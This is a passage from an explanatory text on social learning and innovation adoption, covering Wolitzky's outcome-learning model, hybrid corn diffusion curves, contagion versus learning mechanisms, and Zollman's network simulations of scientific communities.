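The solution is 38 percent. Newcomers keep planting the new seed because they see large harvests that came from the old one, so too many people adopt it.

Now suppose the innovation is pineapple, which nobody grew before. The old method can never produce a pineapple, so a newcomer who sees one knows that the soil is suitable. Suppose that pineapple succeeds 90 percent of the time on suitable soil and never on unsuitable soil. Newcomers initially think there is a 60 percent chance that the soil is suitable. They plant pineapple if their confidence is above 40 percent and are indifferent at exactly 40 percent. If they planted only after seeing a pineapple, the share of people growing it on suitable soil would shrink by a tenth in each generation, because one grower in ten fails. As growers become rarer, seeing no pineapple becomes weaker evidence that the soil is unsuitable.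 When the share reaches 62 percent, a newcomer who sees none is exactly 40 percent confident, and 14 percent of such newcomers plant. This keeps the share at 62 percent, so too few people adopt pineapple where it would grow.

The share of farmers on unsuitable soil who plant pineapple first falls and then rises. Suppose that everyone plants pineapple at first and a tenth of the farmers leave each year. For about 48 years no newcomer on unsuitable soil plants it, and the share falls to less than 1 percent. After that, 14 percent of these newcomers plant it despite having seen no pineapple, so the share climbs back to 14 percent. The average payoff falls from then on, because more people waste their effort on unsuitable soil while nothing changes on suitable soil. Wolitzky proves that when newcomers see one result, the population always reaches a single steady state, though it may reverse direction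 on the way, as it does here. He leaves open whether the population always settles down when newcomers see more results.

A second observation almost eliminates the pineapple problem. If newcomers plant whenever at least one of two people they ask had a pineapple harvest, the share of growers on suitable soil satisfies

x₁ = 1 − (1 − 0.9x₁)²

which gives 99 percent. Nobody on unsuitable soil ever sees a pineapple, so the crop disappears there.

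Cost-saving innovations improve much more slowly. In Wolitzky's extreme case, the old method always succeeds, and the new one almost always succeeds in the good state and almost always fails in the bad one. Think of a vaccine that always works, and of parents who wonder whether the disease is still around. They skip the vaccine only if all K children they hear about are healthy. If the disease is still around, the share who wrongly skip it satisfies

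x₀ = (1 − x₀)^K

This share is 50 percent when K is one, about 25 percent when K is five, and about 6 percent when K is fifty. As fewer parents skip the vaccine, fewer children fall ill, so a newcomer is more likely to hear only of healthy children and skip it herself. With enough observations the mistakes disappear in this case, because in the good state the new method works as well as the old one and the fraction of the loss that must remain is zero.

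Seeing more results doesn't always help. In the online appendix to *Learning from Others' Outcomes*, Wolitzky gives an example in which the old method succeeds 90 percent of the time. The new one succeeds 10 percent of the time in the good state and never in the bad one, but it saves a great deal of money. With two observations there is one stable steady state where success is good news. With three there are two, one with a higher average payoff than with two observations and one with a lower. Newcomers adopt if they see at least one success in the better steady state, but only if they see at least two in the worse one. Either rule can sustain itself. When newcomers demand more successes, fewer of them adopt, so failures become rarer. Each failure is then stronger evidence against the innovation, which justifies the stricter rule.

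The same example with three observations also has a stable steady state on the other side of the line, where success is bad news. About 94 percent use the new method in the good state and 7 percent in the bad one, and newcomers adopt it if they see at least two failures. This steady state captures nearly 90 percent of the possible gain from the innovation, whereas those where success is good news capture less than 10 percent. But a population whose first members knew nothing can't reach it.

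### Which assumptions matter

Wolitzky finds that the effect of differences among farmers depends on whether newcomers can see them. Suppose half the farmers have clay soil, on which the success rates are as before, and half have sandy soil, on which half a dose succeeds 85 percent of the time in the good state and 70 percent in the bad one. If newcomers can't tell which soil a harvest came from, they can learn only from the overall success rate. Even if all farmers use half a dose in the good state, harvests stop being informative once 37.5 percent of farmers use it in the bad state, so the population gets stuck as before.

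Suppose newcomers can see the soil. With large samples, the share using half a dose in the bad state falls to 50 percent, where newcomers learn nothing from clay harvests. They still learn from sandy harvests, which succeed 85 percent of the time in the good state and 80 percent in the bad one. Newcomers therefore keep choosing correctly, and the share in the bad state keeps falling. At 25 percent, they learn nothing from sandy harvests, but clay harvests are informative again because they now fail more often in the good state. The population passes both points and reaches the ideal. Wolitzky shows that this result holds in general if samples are large enough and the share at which harvests become uninformative is not the same for every type.

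The population may also escape if farmers can test half a dose for themselves. If each newcomer has a test that is right 65 percent of the time, those who learn nothing from others' harvests follow their tests. Then 65 percent of them use half a dose in the good state and 35 percent in the bad one. The first share is less than twice the second, so the population stays on the same side of the line. If the test is right 75 percent of the time, the shares are 75 and 25 percent, and newcomers push the population across the line. Only the first generation needs the better test, because the population then starts on the other side. Large samples of harvests take it the rest of the way to the ideal.

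Wolitzky argues that publishing test results at the outset may do little good. They change everyone's initial beliefs, but as long as farmers remain in some doubt and still inclined to try the innovation, the population gets stuck anyway. Publishing how many people use the innovation would be better. In the fertiliser example with very large samples, 82 percent of farmers use half a dose if it pays and 41 percent do if it doesn't, so a survey would show whether it pays.

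People who have never heard of the innovation do not affect the main result, however many there are. They use the old method in both states, so they don't help the population cross the line.

Wolitzky also considers newcomers who don't know how long ago the innovation arrived and interpret what they see as if the population had already settled down. Suppose they expect it to have settled near the ideal, so they take a failed harvest as a sign that half a dose pays. At first everyone uses half a dose, and harvests fail 20 percent of the time in the good state and 30 percent in the bad one. Newcomers see more failures in the bad state, so they adopt half a dose more often there. Reaching the ideal would require the opposite, so the population doesn't settle where they expected.

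The result can fail when there are more than two states. Suppose that half a dose might also be very good, though a little less reliable than the full dose. In some cases a population can then reach the ideal from an uninformed start. This requires newcomers, at some point, to use half a dose if they see either few or many successes, and a full dose if they see a middling number. Wolitzky considers this implausible, and proves that the population cannot reach the ideal if more successes must be either always better news or always worse news.

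The model's most important assumption is probably that people see their neighbours' results but not their choices. Pineapple plants are easy to see, and Wolitzky concedes that the best-known study of pineapple farmers assumes they know what their neighbours plant and how much fertiliser they use. The model fits best where neighbours can't see the choice, as with the amount of fertiliser or a course of medicine.

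### The shortage of cheaper, slightly worse methods

Wolitzky motivates the model with a pattern in health care. *Much cheaper, almost as good* (Nelson, Cohen and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 2,128 comparisons of cost and effectiveness from 887 medical publications. By Wolitzky's account, the innovation raised both cost and quality in 72 percent of cases and lowered both in just 1.6 percent. It improved quality and saved money in 16 percent, and raised cost and lowered quality in 9 percent.

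Nelson and colleagues found that only nine comparisons, or 0.4 percent, met their definition of a good bargain, which was saving at least $100,000 for each year of healthy life lost. One was treating some heart patients with angioplasty, which widens blocked arteries, instead of bypass surgery. Wolitzky reports that each patient lost the equivalent of 13 hours of healthy life and the saving was $4,944, or more than $3 million per year of healthy life lost.

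These counts fit the idea that people find it hard to learn about cost-saving innovations, but they are weak evidence for it because they reflect what researchers chose to evaluate and publish, not what doctors adopted or how they learned. Wolitzky acknowledges many possible explanations.

One is ethical. Kent, Fendrick and Langa, in *New and Dis-Improved*, point out that replacing a standard treatment with a less effective one may conflict with deeply held values, and that trials of such treatments face ethical and methodological obstacles. Darlington, Scarica and colleagues (2022), in *Decrementally cost-effective health technologies in non-inferiority studies*, add that some studies may go unpublished because the treatment did not match the standard one. They also note that the World Health Organization rejects cheaper and less effective HIV treatment because it would create a double standard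 of care.

The counts also depend on when and where researchers look. Darlington and colleagues found 107 cheaper but slightly less effective treatments in studies published from 2005 to 2021. Nearly half of these treatments involved reducing a dose or scaling back treatment. Darlington and colleagues set no minimum for the savings, so their total isn't comparable with the eight innovations that Nelson and colleagues found, but they also attribute the higher count partly to the growing number of trials that test whether a treatment is nearly as good as the standard one.

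In *Trial-based economic evaluations of non-drug interventions*, 49 percent of 150 treatments raised both cost and quality, and 6 percent lowered both. In *Taking stock of cost-effectiveness analysis of healthcare in China*, both rose in 70 percent of 296 comparisons and fell in about 3 percent. Methods that save money but lower quality are rare in every count, though their share varies by a factor of nearly four.

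The model predicts that people use cost-saving innovations about as often as the success rates in the two states allow, which may be too often. In the fertiliser example, 41 percent of farmers use half a dose when it doesn't pay. The model doesn't directly predict that such innovations are rare, so Wolitzky has to add that inventors have less reason to develop methods that people won't adopt efficiently. This is plausible for governments and charities, but Wolitzky notes that private firms might prefer to develop innovations that people adopt too widely.

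The model also only partly explains the other motivating puzzle, why Kenyan maize farmers use more fertiliser than is profitable. With very large samples, at least two thirds of the farmers in the example use half a dose when it pays, as long as they initially lean even slightly towards it. If they initially lean the other way, nobody tries it, but that is because they are pessimistic about it, not because harvests are hard to interpret.

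Wolitzky proposes a more direct test. Adoption should depend more closely on local conditions for outcome-improving innovations than for cost-saving ones. For example, soil quality should better explain where farmers plant a high-yield variety than where they plant one that only saves labour. Wolitzky knew of no data that could test this directly.

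## The shape and pace of the adoption curve

Economists have had detailed local records of the adoption of one outcome-improving innovation, hybrid corn, since the 1950s. Breeders make hybrid corn seed by crossing inbred lines. It yields more than ordinary seed, but a farmer who replants part of her harvest loses much of the gain, so she has to buy new seed every year to keep it.

### Hybrid corn, district by district

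Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted a logistic curve to each:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the percentage in year t, K is the ceiling it approaches, a fixes the position of the curve in time, and b measures how fast farmers switch. An area takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling if b is 1, and eight years if b is 0.5. Iowa's b was 1.02 and Tennessee's was 0.34.

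Areas also started at different times. Iowa reached a tenth of its ceiling in 1936 and Georgia in about 1948. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, so a late start there doesn't mean farmers were slow to learn.

Farmers switched faster where they had more to gain. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest where corn already grew well. Griliches found that across the 132 districts, the yield gain and the amount of corn on the average farm together accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in speed. A district with twice the yield gain switched about 1.6 times as fast, and one with twice as much corn per farm switched about 1.4 times as fast.

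Good corn land also tended to have richer farmers. A measure of farmers' living standards added nothing significant to the comparison between states. But Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, conceded that it is very hard to tell whether an area adopted slowly because its corn was poor or because its people were poor.

Griliches suggested that farmers react more quickly to a larger gain partly because they need less time to notice it. A simple learning model shows how much less. Suppose the old corn yields 40 bushels an acre and a farmer expects only 35 from the new one. Her opinion is as firm as if it rested on ten harvests. If the new corn actually yields 48, seven average harvests bring her estimate above 40, because (10 × 35 + 7 × 48)/17 is 40.4. If it yields 44, she needs thirteen. In general she needs

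s(c − m)/(y − c)

harvests, rounded up, where m is the yield she expects, s is the number of harvests her opinion is worth, c is the old yield and y is the true new one. Doubling the gain, y − c, halves the evidence that every farmer needs. If farmers switch as soon as they are convinced, the whole population then moves exactly twice as fast. The relationship that Griliches found across districts was positive but weaker than that.

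### The simulated village

Bala and Goyal compared adoption in their simulated village with Griliches's curves. Three of the four hundred farmers planted the new crop at first. By season 25 one of them had given up after bad harvests, but the other two had persuaded the farmers around them. By season 50 these two clusters were almost touching, and 15 percent of the village grew the crop. The share was 41 percent at season 100, and adoption was nearly complete by season 200. A logistic curve fits the simulated shares with an R² of 0.987, within the range Griliches obtained. The simulated curve also has occasional brief dips, as real adoption curves do.

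In another run, the good kind of crop succeeded 57 percent of the time instead of 55, the bad kind succeeded 43 percent of the time instead of 45, and adoption took about half as long. The change speeds up learning in two ways. The lead of successes over failures grows by 0.14 per planting instead of 0.10, and each success in that lead multiplies a farmer's odds that the crop is good by 57/43 instead of 55/45. Together, these effects raise the logarithm of her odds by an average of 0.039 per planting instead of 0.020, so the evidence builds up almost twice as fast.

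### Contagion, influence and learning

Farmers who learn from harvests can thus produce a logistic curve, but so can people who learn nothing. H. Peyton Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, compared three ways in which adoption by some people can lead others to adopt. Let x be the share of people who have adopted and x′ the speed at which it is growing.

Under contagion, people adopt after hearing about the innovation, as they might catch a cold:

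x′ = (a + bx)(1 − x)

People hear about an innovation from outside sources, such as advertising, at rate a, and from people who have adopted it at rate bx, where x is the fraction of the population that has adopted. Marketing researchers call this the Bass model. If a is zero, adoption follows a logistic curve.

Under social influence, people adopt once enough others have done so, however those others fared. Each person has a threshold, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower:

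x′ = c[F(x) − x]

The term in brackets is the share of people who have seen enough adopters to switch but haven't yet, and c is the rate at which they switch.

Under social learning, people adopt once the results convince them. The evidence available to them depends on how much people have used the innovation so far. Let r be the sum of x over all past seasons, so that ten seasons at 10 percent count as much as one season at 100 percent. Then

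x′ = c[F(r) − x]

where F(r) is now the share of people whom that much evidence would convince. People differ in how much they need because they start with different opinions, hold them more or less firmly, and have different costs.

### A slow start and a sudden take-off

Suppose 2.3 percent of farmers are optimistic enough to plant the new crop without any evidence. The others switch as soon as they have heard enough about it, and their thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If each farmer hears about ten random plots every season, a threshold of 1 means ten reports on the new crop.

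| Season | Share growing the new crop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 5.8% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 9 | 15% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 11 | 57% |
| 12 | 96% |

The crop takes eight seasons to reach 10 percent adoption and only four more to reach 96 percent. In the first season, a typical farmer has about a one in five chance of hearing about even one plot of the new crop. Each farmer who adopts it adds to the evidence everyone else hears, so reports come in faster. Adoption also reaches the middle of the bell curve, where each extra report convinces many more people than it did at the start. A logistic curve that took eight seasons to go from 2.3 to 10 percent would need about 27 more to reach 96 percent.

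An observer in season 8 might conclude that the crop was not catching on. Nothing about the crop changes after that, and no new source of information appears.

### What each mechanism rules out

Whether data can tell these mechanisms apart depends on which curves each one cannot produce. For contagion, the useful quantity is

x′ / [x(1 − x)]

Young calls this the relative hazard rate, which is the rate at which the remaining people adopt, divided by the share x who have already adopted. It equals the slope of the logarithm of x/(1 − x), so it is constant on a logistic curve.

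Under contagion the relative hazard rate can never rise, however much people differ. Someone who hears from outside sources at rate a and from adopters at rate bx has a relative rate of a/x + b, which falls or stays the same as x grows. The people who hear about the innovation most readily adopt first, which lowers the average rate among those who remain. In the village in the table, the relative hazard rate rises from 0.11 at the start to 1.6 when half the farmers have switched, so contagion could not have produced that curve.

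Social influence allows such a take-off. Differentiating its equation gives

x″ = c x′ [f(x) − 1]

where x″ is the acceleration and f(x) is the density of thresholds at x. Adoption speeds up wherever thresholds are packed more closely than if people were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Where there are no thresholds at all, growth slows at rate c as the last people who have seen enough get round to switching. It can't slow any faster than that. Equivalently, x + x′/c can never fall, because it equals F(x).

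Under social learning, x + x′/c equals F(r), so it can't fall either. Any single adoption curve along which x + x′/c never falls fits influence with one set of thresholds and learning with another, so we need more than the curve to choose between them.

The start of the adoption curve can help distinguish learning from influence. Under learning, the first adopters are people who need no evidence, since nobody has used the innovation yet. Growth slows as these people run out, and picks up again after their results have persuaded others. Under influence, adoption can accelerate from the first day. This test fails if many people need very little evidence, and it requires accurate records of the first few adopters.

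Comparing places is a better way to tell whether people learn from results or respond only to how many others have adopted. Suppose two villages have the same kinds of people, and 20 percent of each now grow a crop. One village has grown it for ten years, and the other reached 20 percent last month because a merchant gave away seed. Adoption should now grow equally fast in both if people respond only to the number of adopters, but faster in the village with ten years of harvests if they learn from results.

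### The Iowa farmers

Young illustrated his approach with a famous survey of farmers who grew hybrid corn. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the sociologist Bryce Ryan had an assistant, Neal Gross, interview farmers about the seed in the Iowa communities of Scranton and Grand Junction in the early 1940s. *Agricultural Innovation* puts the number surveyed at 259. Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that some farmers used the seed at least ten years before others did.

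Everett Rogers reports in *Diffusion of Innovations* that about 10 percent of these farmers had adopted by 1933, 40 percent by 1936, and all but two by 1941. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters, x/(1 − x), rose from 0.11 to 0.67 in the first three years and to about 128 in the next five. Its logarithm grew by 0.60 a year before 1936 and by 1.05 a year afterwards. Learning and influence can both produce this increase in the growth rate, but contagion cannot.

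The later figure depends on only two farmers having held out. If five had, it would be 0.87 a year, still a clear rise. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The farmers were recalling decisions up to thirteen years old, and the curve has only about fourteen yearly points. Acceleration is a difference between differences, so a few misremembered dates can change it substantially.

Hybrids covered 0.7 percent of Iowa's corn land in 1933, 6 percent in 1935, 90 percent in 1940 and 99.5 percent in 1943. The logarithm of the ratio of hybrid to other corn acreage grew by 1.10 a year in the first interval, 0.99 in the second and 1.03 in the third. This is almost exactly a logistic curve, which contagion could easily have produced. Hybrid corn therefore passes the test for contagion when we count acres across the state, even though it fails when we count farmers in two Iowa communities.

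The two counts differ partly because farmers experimented. Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids the first time he tried them. A farmer who adopted in 1933 might have planted a small part of his land that year and the rest a few years later. This caution is evidence of learning, since a farmer who only needed to hear about the seed would have no reason to test it on a small plot first.

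The speed-up after 1936 may also have a cause that Young's equations leave out. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, argues that hybrid seed wasn't profitable when the first farmers adopted it. In Iowa's field trials from 1926 to 1933, hybrids yielded about 9 percent more than ordinary corn, not the 15 to 20 percent that Griliches assumed. Farmers could expect four to six extra bushels an acre, but with seed at about $3 an acre and corn at 32 cents a bushel, they needed about nine to cover the cost of the seed.

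Sutch attributes the early adoption to salesmanship. Pioneer, the leading seed company, gave some farmers seed for half their land in return for half of the extra crop. Its founder, Henry A. Wallace, became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933, and his department promoted hybrids too. During the drought of 1936, hybrids in many parts of Iowa yielded about twice as much as other corn on the same farm. The hybrid share of Iowa's corn land rose by 21 percentage points the next year, and Illinois's by 22. The seed companies later bred better hybrids, so late adopters were offered a better product than early adopters had been.

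Farmers all learned from the drought at the same time by seeing what it did to their fields, and they could have done so without asking anybody. In a model with constant rates, a shock like this raises the relative hazard rate and makes contagion look impossible, even if contagion accounts for all adoption before and after it.

### One curve, several causes

Suppose that adoption follows a perfect logistic curve, x′ = bx(1 − x). Each mechanism can produce it exactly.

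- Under contagion, people hear about the innovation only from adopters, at rate bx.
- Under influence, the share of people with thresholds of x or lower is x + (b/c)x(1 − x), which is a valid distribution as long as b is no greater than c.
- Under learning, people switch as soon as they are convinced, and the share who remain unconvinced shrinks by the same proportion with each unit of evidence, F(r) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−br), where x₀ is the share who need no evidence.

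Adoption also follows a logistic curve when newcomers ask two people and use Bayes' rule. Frick and Ishii found that the curve can be S-shaped when buyers deliberately wait for news from others.

An adoption curve can be S-shaped even if people don't affect one another at all. Suppose farmers differ in how large a gain they need before they buy hybrid seed, and these required gains follow a bell curve. If the actual gain rises steadily, because breeders improve the seed or its price falls, the share of farmers who buy it traces an S over time. Griliches remarked that this curve, the cumulative normal, is almost the same as the logistic over the usual range of data. Looking back on the corn study, Griliches later described rising relative yields and a falling price as major driving forces.

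A close fit to the logistic curve does little to show which mechanism produced it. In Griliches's data the r² was 0.89 or more in every state, but he left out the years when adoption in an area was below 5 percent or above 95 percent of its ceiling, because small errors have too much influence there. Leaving them out is sensible if the logistic is only a "summary device", as Griliches called it, but the excluded years include the earliest ones, when the mechanisms differ most.

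The simulated village shows how misleading the fit can be. A logistic curve through its shares at seasons 50 and 100 would start with about seventeen growers, but the village started with three. The logarithm of the ratio of growers to non-growers rose by 0.063 a season over the first fifty seasons and by 0.027 over the next fifty. Contagion among different kinds of people would also produce a falling rate, but these farmers apply Bayes' rule to harvests. Their curve slows because everyone in the middle of a cluster has already switched, so only growers at its edge have anyone left to persuade.

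Combining data from different places also distorts the curve. Illinois as a whole had a b of 0.79, but in six of its nine districts b was between 0.98 and 1.18. When districts switch quickly but at different times, the state as a whole appears to switch slowly. Someone inferring farmers' thresholds from the state's curve would greatly overestimate how much those thresholds varied.

### Using more than the curve

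The most recent study to apply Young's tests is Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet's (2026) *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, which covers about 103,000 small solar installations in Catalonia, nearly all of them on homes. From June 2016 to May 2024 the total followed a logistic curve with a b of 1.46 a year and its steepest point in January 2023. When they allowed for adoption without imitation, they estimated its rate as zero, and they concluded that imitation was a main cause of adoption. When they applied Young's tests, they found no clear evidence that influence or learning played a distinctive part.

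This result favours contagion only weakly, because learning with the right thresholds would give the same logistic curve and the same estimate of zero. The fit was also worst when there were fewer than a thousand installations, the stage that matters most for telling the two apart. And the surveys that Callau-Boix and colleagues cite suggest that people do learn. In Sweden, buyers spoke to owners mainly to confirm that the panels worked and that buying them was feasible. In Texas, talking to neighbours who had panels was the most effective way to speed up a decision.

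Callau-Boix and colleagues also tried to measure outside shocks. They multiplied the contagion rate by a factor χ that can change from month to month, worked out the values of χ that would reproduce the observed installations, and compared them with energy prices, subsidies and tax rules. Public perception of these factors, which they gauged from Google searches for terms such as "solar tax", mattered more than the factors themselves. This method can show when something unusual happened, but it can't test the contagion mechanism, because if χ can take any value in any month, the model can fit any curve.

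Hybrid corn provides more direct evidence, because farmers reported both when they first heard of the seed and when they adopted it. According to *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a farm extension booklet, Iowa farmers adopted it on average seven years after first becoming aware of it. Ryan and Gross's farmers typically heard about the seed from salesmen but credited neighbours with persuading them. If hearing about the seed had been enough, the delay would have been much shorter. A seed shortage could explain some of the delay in the early 1930s, but Griliches found only local and temporary shortages after that. The delay is therefore strong evidence against simple contagion.

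It doesn't separate learning from influence, since a farmer might wait seven years for better evidence or for more company. Data on who knows whom can help. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) uses information about the people around each adopter to infer which process best explains when that person adopted. Under simple contagion, each contact with an adopter has its own chance of passing on the behaviour. Under complex contagion, a person adopts when a large enough fraction of her neighbours have. A person may also adopt spontaneously.

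Simple and threshold contagion can produce similar adoption totals, but they differ in how many neighbours must adopt before a person does. Someone with fifty neighbours may adopt after one of them does under simple contagion, but would need ten under a threshold of one fifth. The method doesn't include learning from results. A farmer who switches after ten neighbours have adopted may have been waiting for ten adopters or for ten good harvests, and only data on harvest results can distinguish the two.

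## How many links: speed against reliability

People who hear from more neighbours gather evidence faster, so a village with more links should agree on a crop sooner. But links also spread results that are misleading by chance, as happens when a whole society watches the same Royal Family. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used Bala and Goyal's model to measure how much reliability a community loses by learning faster.

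### Four researchers and one tally

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one. Researchers A, B, C and D put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent respectively, so only C and D try it. The new treatment is better, but each experiment has a 40 percent chance of suggesting that it is worse. Such a result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

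If both experiments mislead, D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86. She was the most optimistic, so all four now use the familiar treatment and learn nothing more about the new one. The probability of this is 0.4², or 16 percent. If D had not heard C's result, her odds would have been 1.29 and she would have run another experiment.

The 16 percent covers only the first round. When all four see every result, they share one tally, and the group gives up once failures outnumber successes by two. The formula for a lone farmer gives a probability of (0.4/0.6)², or 44 percent, that this ever happens. D would face the same risk working alone. If C and D never heard each other's results, C would give up with probability 67 percent and D with probability 44 percent, so both would give up only 30 percent of the time. As long as one of them continues, her results can still persuade the others to resume.

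### Rings, wheels and complete networks

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers arranged in rings, wheels and complete networks. A wheel is a ring with one member who sees everyone and is seen by everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else.

Each researcher starts with a random level of confidence, between 0 and 100 percent, that the new method is better. In every round she tries the method she prefers 1,000 times. The familiar method works 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. A run ends when everyone has returned to the familiar method, or when everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

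Across 10,000 runs at each size, the ring was the most reliable, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order was reversed for speed. With ten researchers, everyone ends up on the better method in about 97 percent of simulations of this kind in a ring and 89 percent in a complete network.

We can work out the 89 percent without a computer. In a complete network, the most confident researcher is the last to quit. Like a lone farmer's, her chance of ever quitting is about equal to the odds she initially gives against the new method. The most confident of ten people is about 91 percent sure on average, and averaging the odds over all the possible draws gives a failure rate of about one in nine. For n researchers it is roughly

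1/(n − 1)

She sees up to ten times as many results as she would alone, so she reaches a verdict sooner, but the verdict is no more reliable. In a ring, people on opposite sides see separate results, like Bala and Goyal's locally independent farmers, so one can persist after the others have quit.

The complete network also becomes faster as it grows, because everybody sees each new member's results, while a larger ring is slower because a discovery has further to travel.

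Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that exist) best predicted success, and sparser networks did better. Networks also did better when a person's neighbours were less often linked to each other. How unequally the links were distributed made no difference, so a central figure like the one in the wheel does harm by adding links, not by being central.

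Four of the five most reliable six-person networks would have split in two if they had lost any one link. The five fastest were each missing at most three of the possible links. Zollman compared the complete network with the most reliable one to see why they differed. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed method in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

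The trade-off between speed and reliability exists only when the new method is better. If the familiar method is better, everyone ends up using it in every network, and extra links only speed this up.

### The effect is confined to hard problems

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the three networks held whatever the gap between the methods' success rates. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with success rates for the better method from 50.1 to 70 percent, up to 6,000 trials a round and up to 100 people, running each combination at least 10,000 times. It found that sparse networks have an advantage only when learning is difficult because the methods are nearly equal, the group is small or each person runs few trials.

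The table shows why the gap matters for ten researchers running 1,000 trials each. The middle columns are simple calculations from the success rates.

| Success rate of the better method | Chance that one researcher's 1,000 trials show more failures than successes | Effect of an average batch on the odds | Advantage of the ring over the complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | × 1.01 | About 8 percentage points |
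| 51% | 25% | × 2.2 | Less than 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | × 150 | None |

At 52.5 percent, a single round nearly always shows which option is better, so a group seldom has a run of misleading results to share. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring less reliable than the complete network, but in most settings it was slower and no more reliable.

Larger groups also lose little by sharing everything. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1 percent, the complete network succeeded 99.12 percent of the time, close to the 99 percent that 1/(n − 1) implies. The ring always succeeded, a gain of less than one percentage point, but it took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. If a round lasted a month, the ring would need about 165 years.

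Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that we should be less confident that the effect occurs in real communities, because nobody knows which settings describe them. For farmers, the hard case seems realistic. If a crop succeeds either 55 or 45 percent of the time, one harvest changes a farmer's odds between those two rates by about a fifth. A typical batch of 1,000 trials in Zollman's hardest case changes the odds by about 13 percent. The farmer's gap is fifty times larger, but she has only one harvest a year, so she learns about as little in a season as Zollman's researchers learn in a round.

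Sharing less evidence would still be an odd response to a shortage of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest demanding more data before anyone accepts or rejects a method, or encouraging people to keep testing a method that looks worse. They also re-examined an earlier model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight people use the option with the better record except in a fixed share of rounds, when they try the other one. When people experiment in 5 percent of rounds, the ring does better than the complete network. When they experiment in 35 percent, the complete network does better, because someone is always testing each option. Both differences shrink as the better option becomes easier to recognise.

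### Stubborn people in place of missing links

Zollman found another remedy in 2010, using a version of the model in which neither method's success rate is known in advance and people can believe it to be any value. A researcher's opinion of a method works like an imaginary record of α successes and β failures. She estimates the success rate as α/(α + β) and adds each real result to the record. At first Zollman drew α and β at random between 0 and 4, so a single round of 1,000 trials far outweighed anyone's initial opinion. The ring was again the most reliable network after 10,000 rounds, and the complete network the least.

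Zollman then gave the researchers stronger initial beliefs by basing them on longer records of imaginary trials. Suppose a researcher believes that a method works 51 percent of the time, and her first 1,000 trials produce only 480 successes. If her initial belief counts as much as four trials, her estimate falls to 48 percent and she switches to a method she rates at 50 percent. If it counts as much as 4,000 trials, her estimate is still 50.4 percent, so she continues and may find out that the first round was unlucky.

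When researchers started with imaginary records of several thousand trials, the ranking reversed and the complete network did best. They no longer gave up on a method too soon, so sharing everything helped them agree. The ring, where each researcher has only two neighbours, did worst because many stubborn researchers had still not agreed when the simulation stopped. Sparse links and stubbornness each keep both methods in use long enough for a fair test, but together they can keep the worse method in use too long.

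Later work has found other substitutes for sparse links. In *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning*, groups in the same kind of model learn better when their members have a moderate confirmation bias than when they have none. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that variety in what people try matters only when the problem is hard. Many social ways of preserving that variety also have serious drawbacks, because they slow agreement and some tend to divide a community into opposing camps.

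### Larger groups and deadlines

In *Group problem solving*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) let up to 96 people choose between options that succeed 50 and 49 percent of the time. Each person tries one option per period, and opinions again start out weak. Jonard and colleagues counted how many people were using the better option after 2,000 and 10,000 periods.

After 2,000 periods, sparser networks did better only in groups of up to eight people, and in larger groups the best density was about 35 percent of possible links. After 10,000 periods, sparser networks did better only in groups of up to twelve, and the best density in larger groups was about 20 percent. The sparsest networks did badly in larger groups partly because they hadn't finished learning. The best density would probably fall further if people had more time.

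Networks with the same average result can carry very different risks. In a group of 48 with the fewest possible links, an average of about 80 percent of people were using the better option after 2,000 periods, and most runs were close to that figure. With 78 percent of possible links, the average was again about 80 percent, but everyone was using the better option in roughly three runs out of four and no one was in the rest. A government that wants to avoid total failure would prefer the sparse network, although that network never gets everybody onto the better option within 2,000 periods.

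A failure rate of one in four is far above the 2 percent or so that 1/(n − 1) gives for 48 people, probably because nobody in this version begins with an opinion worth more than eight trials. In Zollman's 2007 model, a larger group usually includes someone who is almost certain that the new method is better, whereas here it only adds people whom early results can sway.

Jonard and colleagues also divided 96 people into tightly linked clusters and moved some of the links to join people at random. Clusters of 12 to 24 people did best when about a tenth of the links had been moved. Each cluster could then settle on an option by itself, and the few outside links let successful clusters correct the others. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2024) show in *Experimentation in Networks* that welfare is also highest at an intermediate density of links when people look ahead.

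Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025), in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake of Uncertain Science*, find that when people are unbiased, a densely connected scientific community makes the public less likely to favour the correct theory. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026), Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin simulate scientists who compare two theories of combustion and receive new observations whatever they believe. When the evidence turns against the theory they favour, sixteen scientists in a complete network switch to the other after a period of uncertainty. This fits Zollman's explanation of the trade-off, which depends on people having to use a method to learn about it. Scientists who keep receiving evidence about a theory they have rejected can't abandon it for good because of early bad luck.

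### Seeing who has adopted and deciding whether to look

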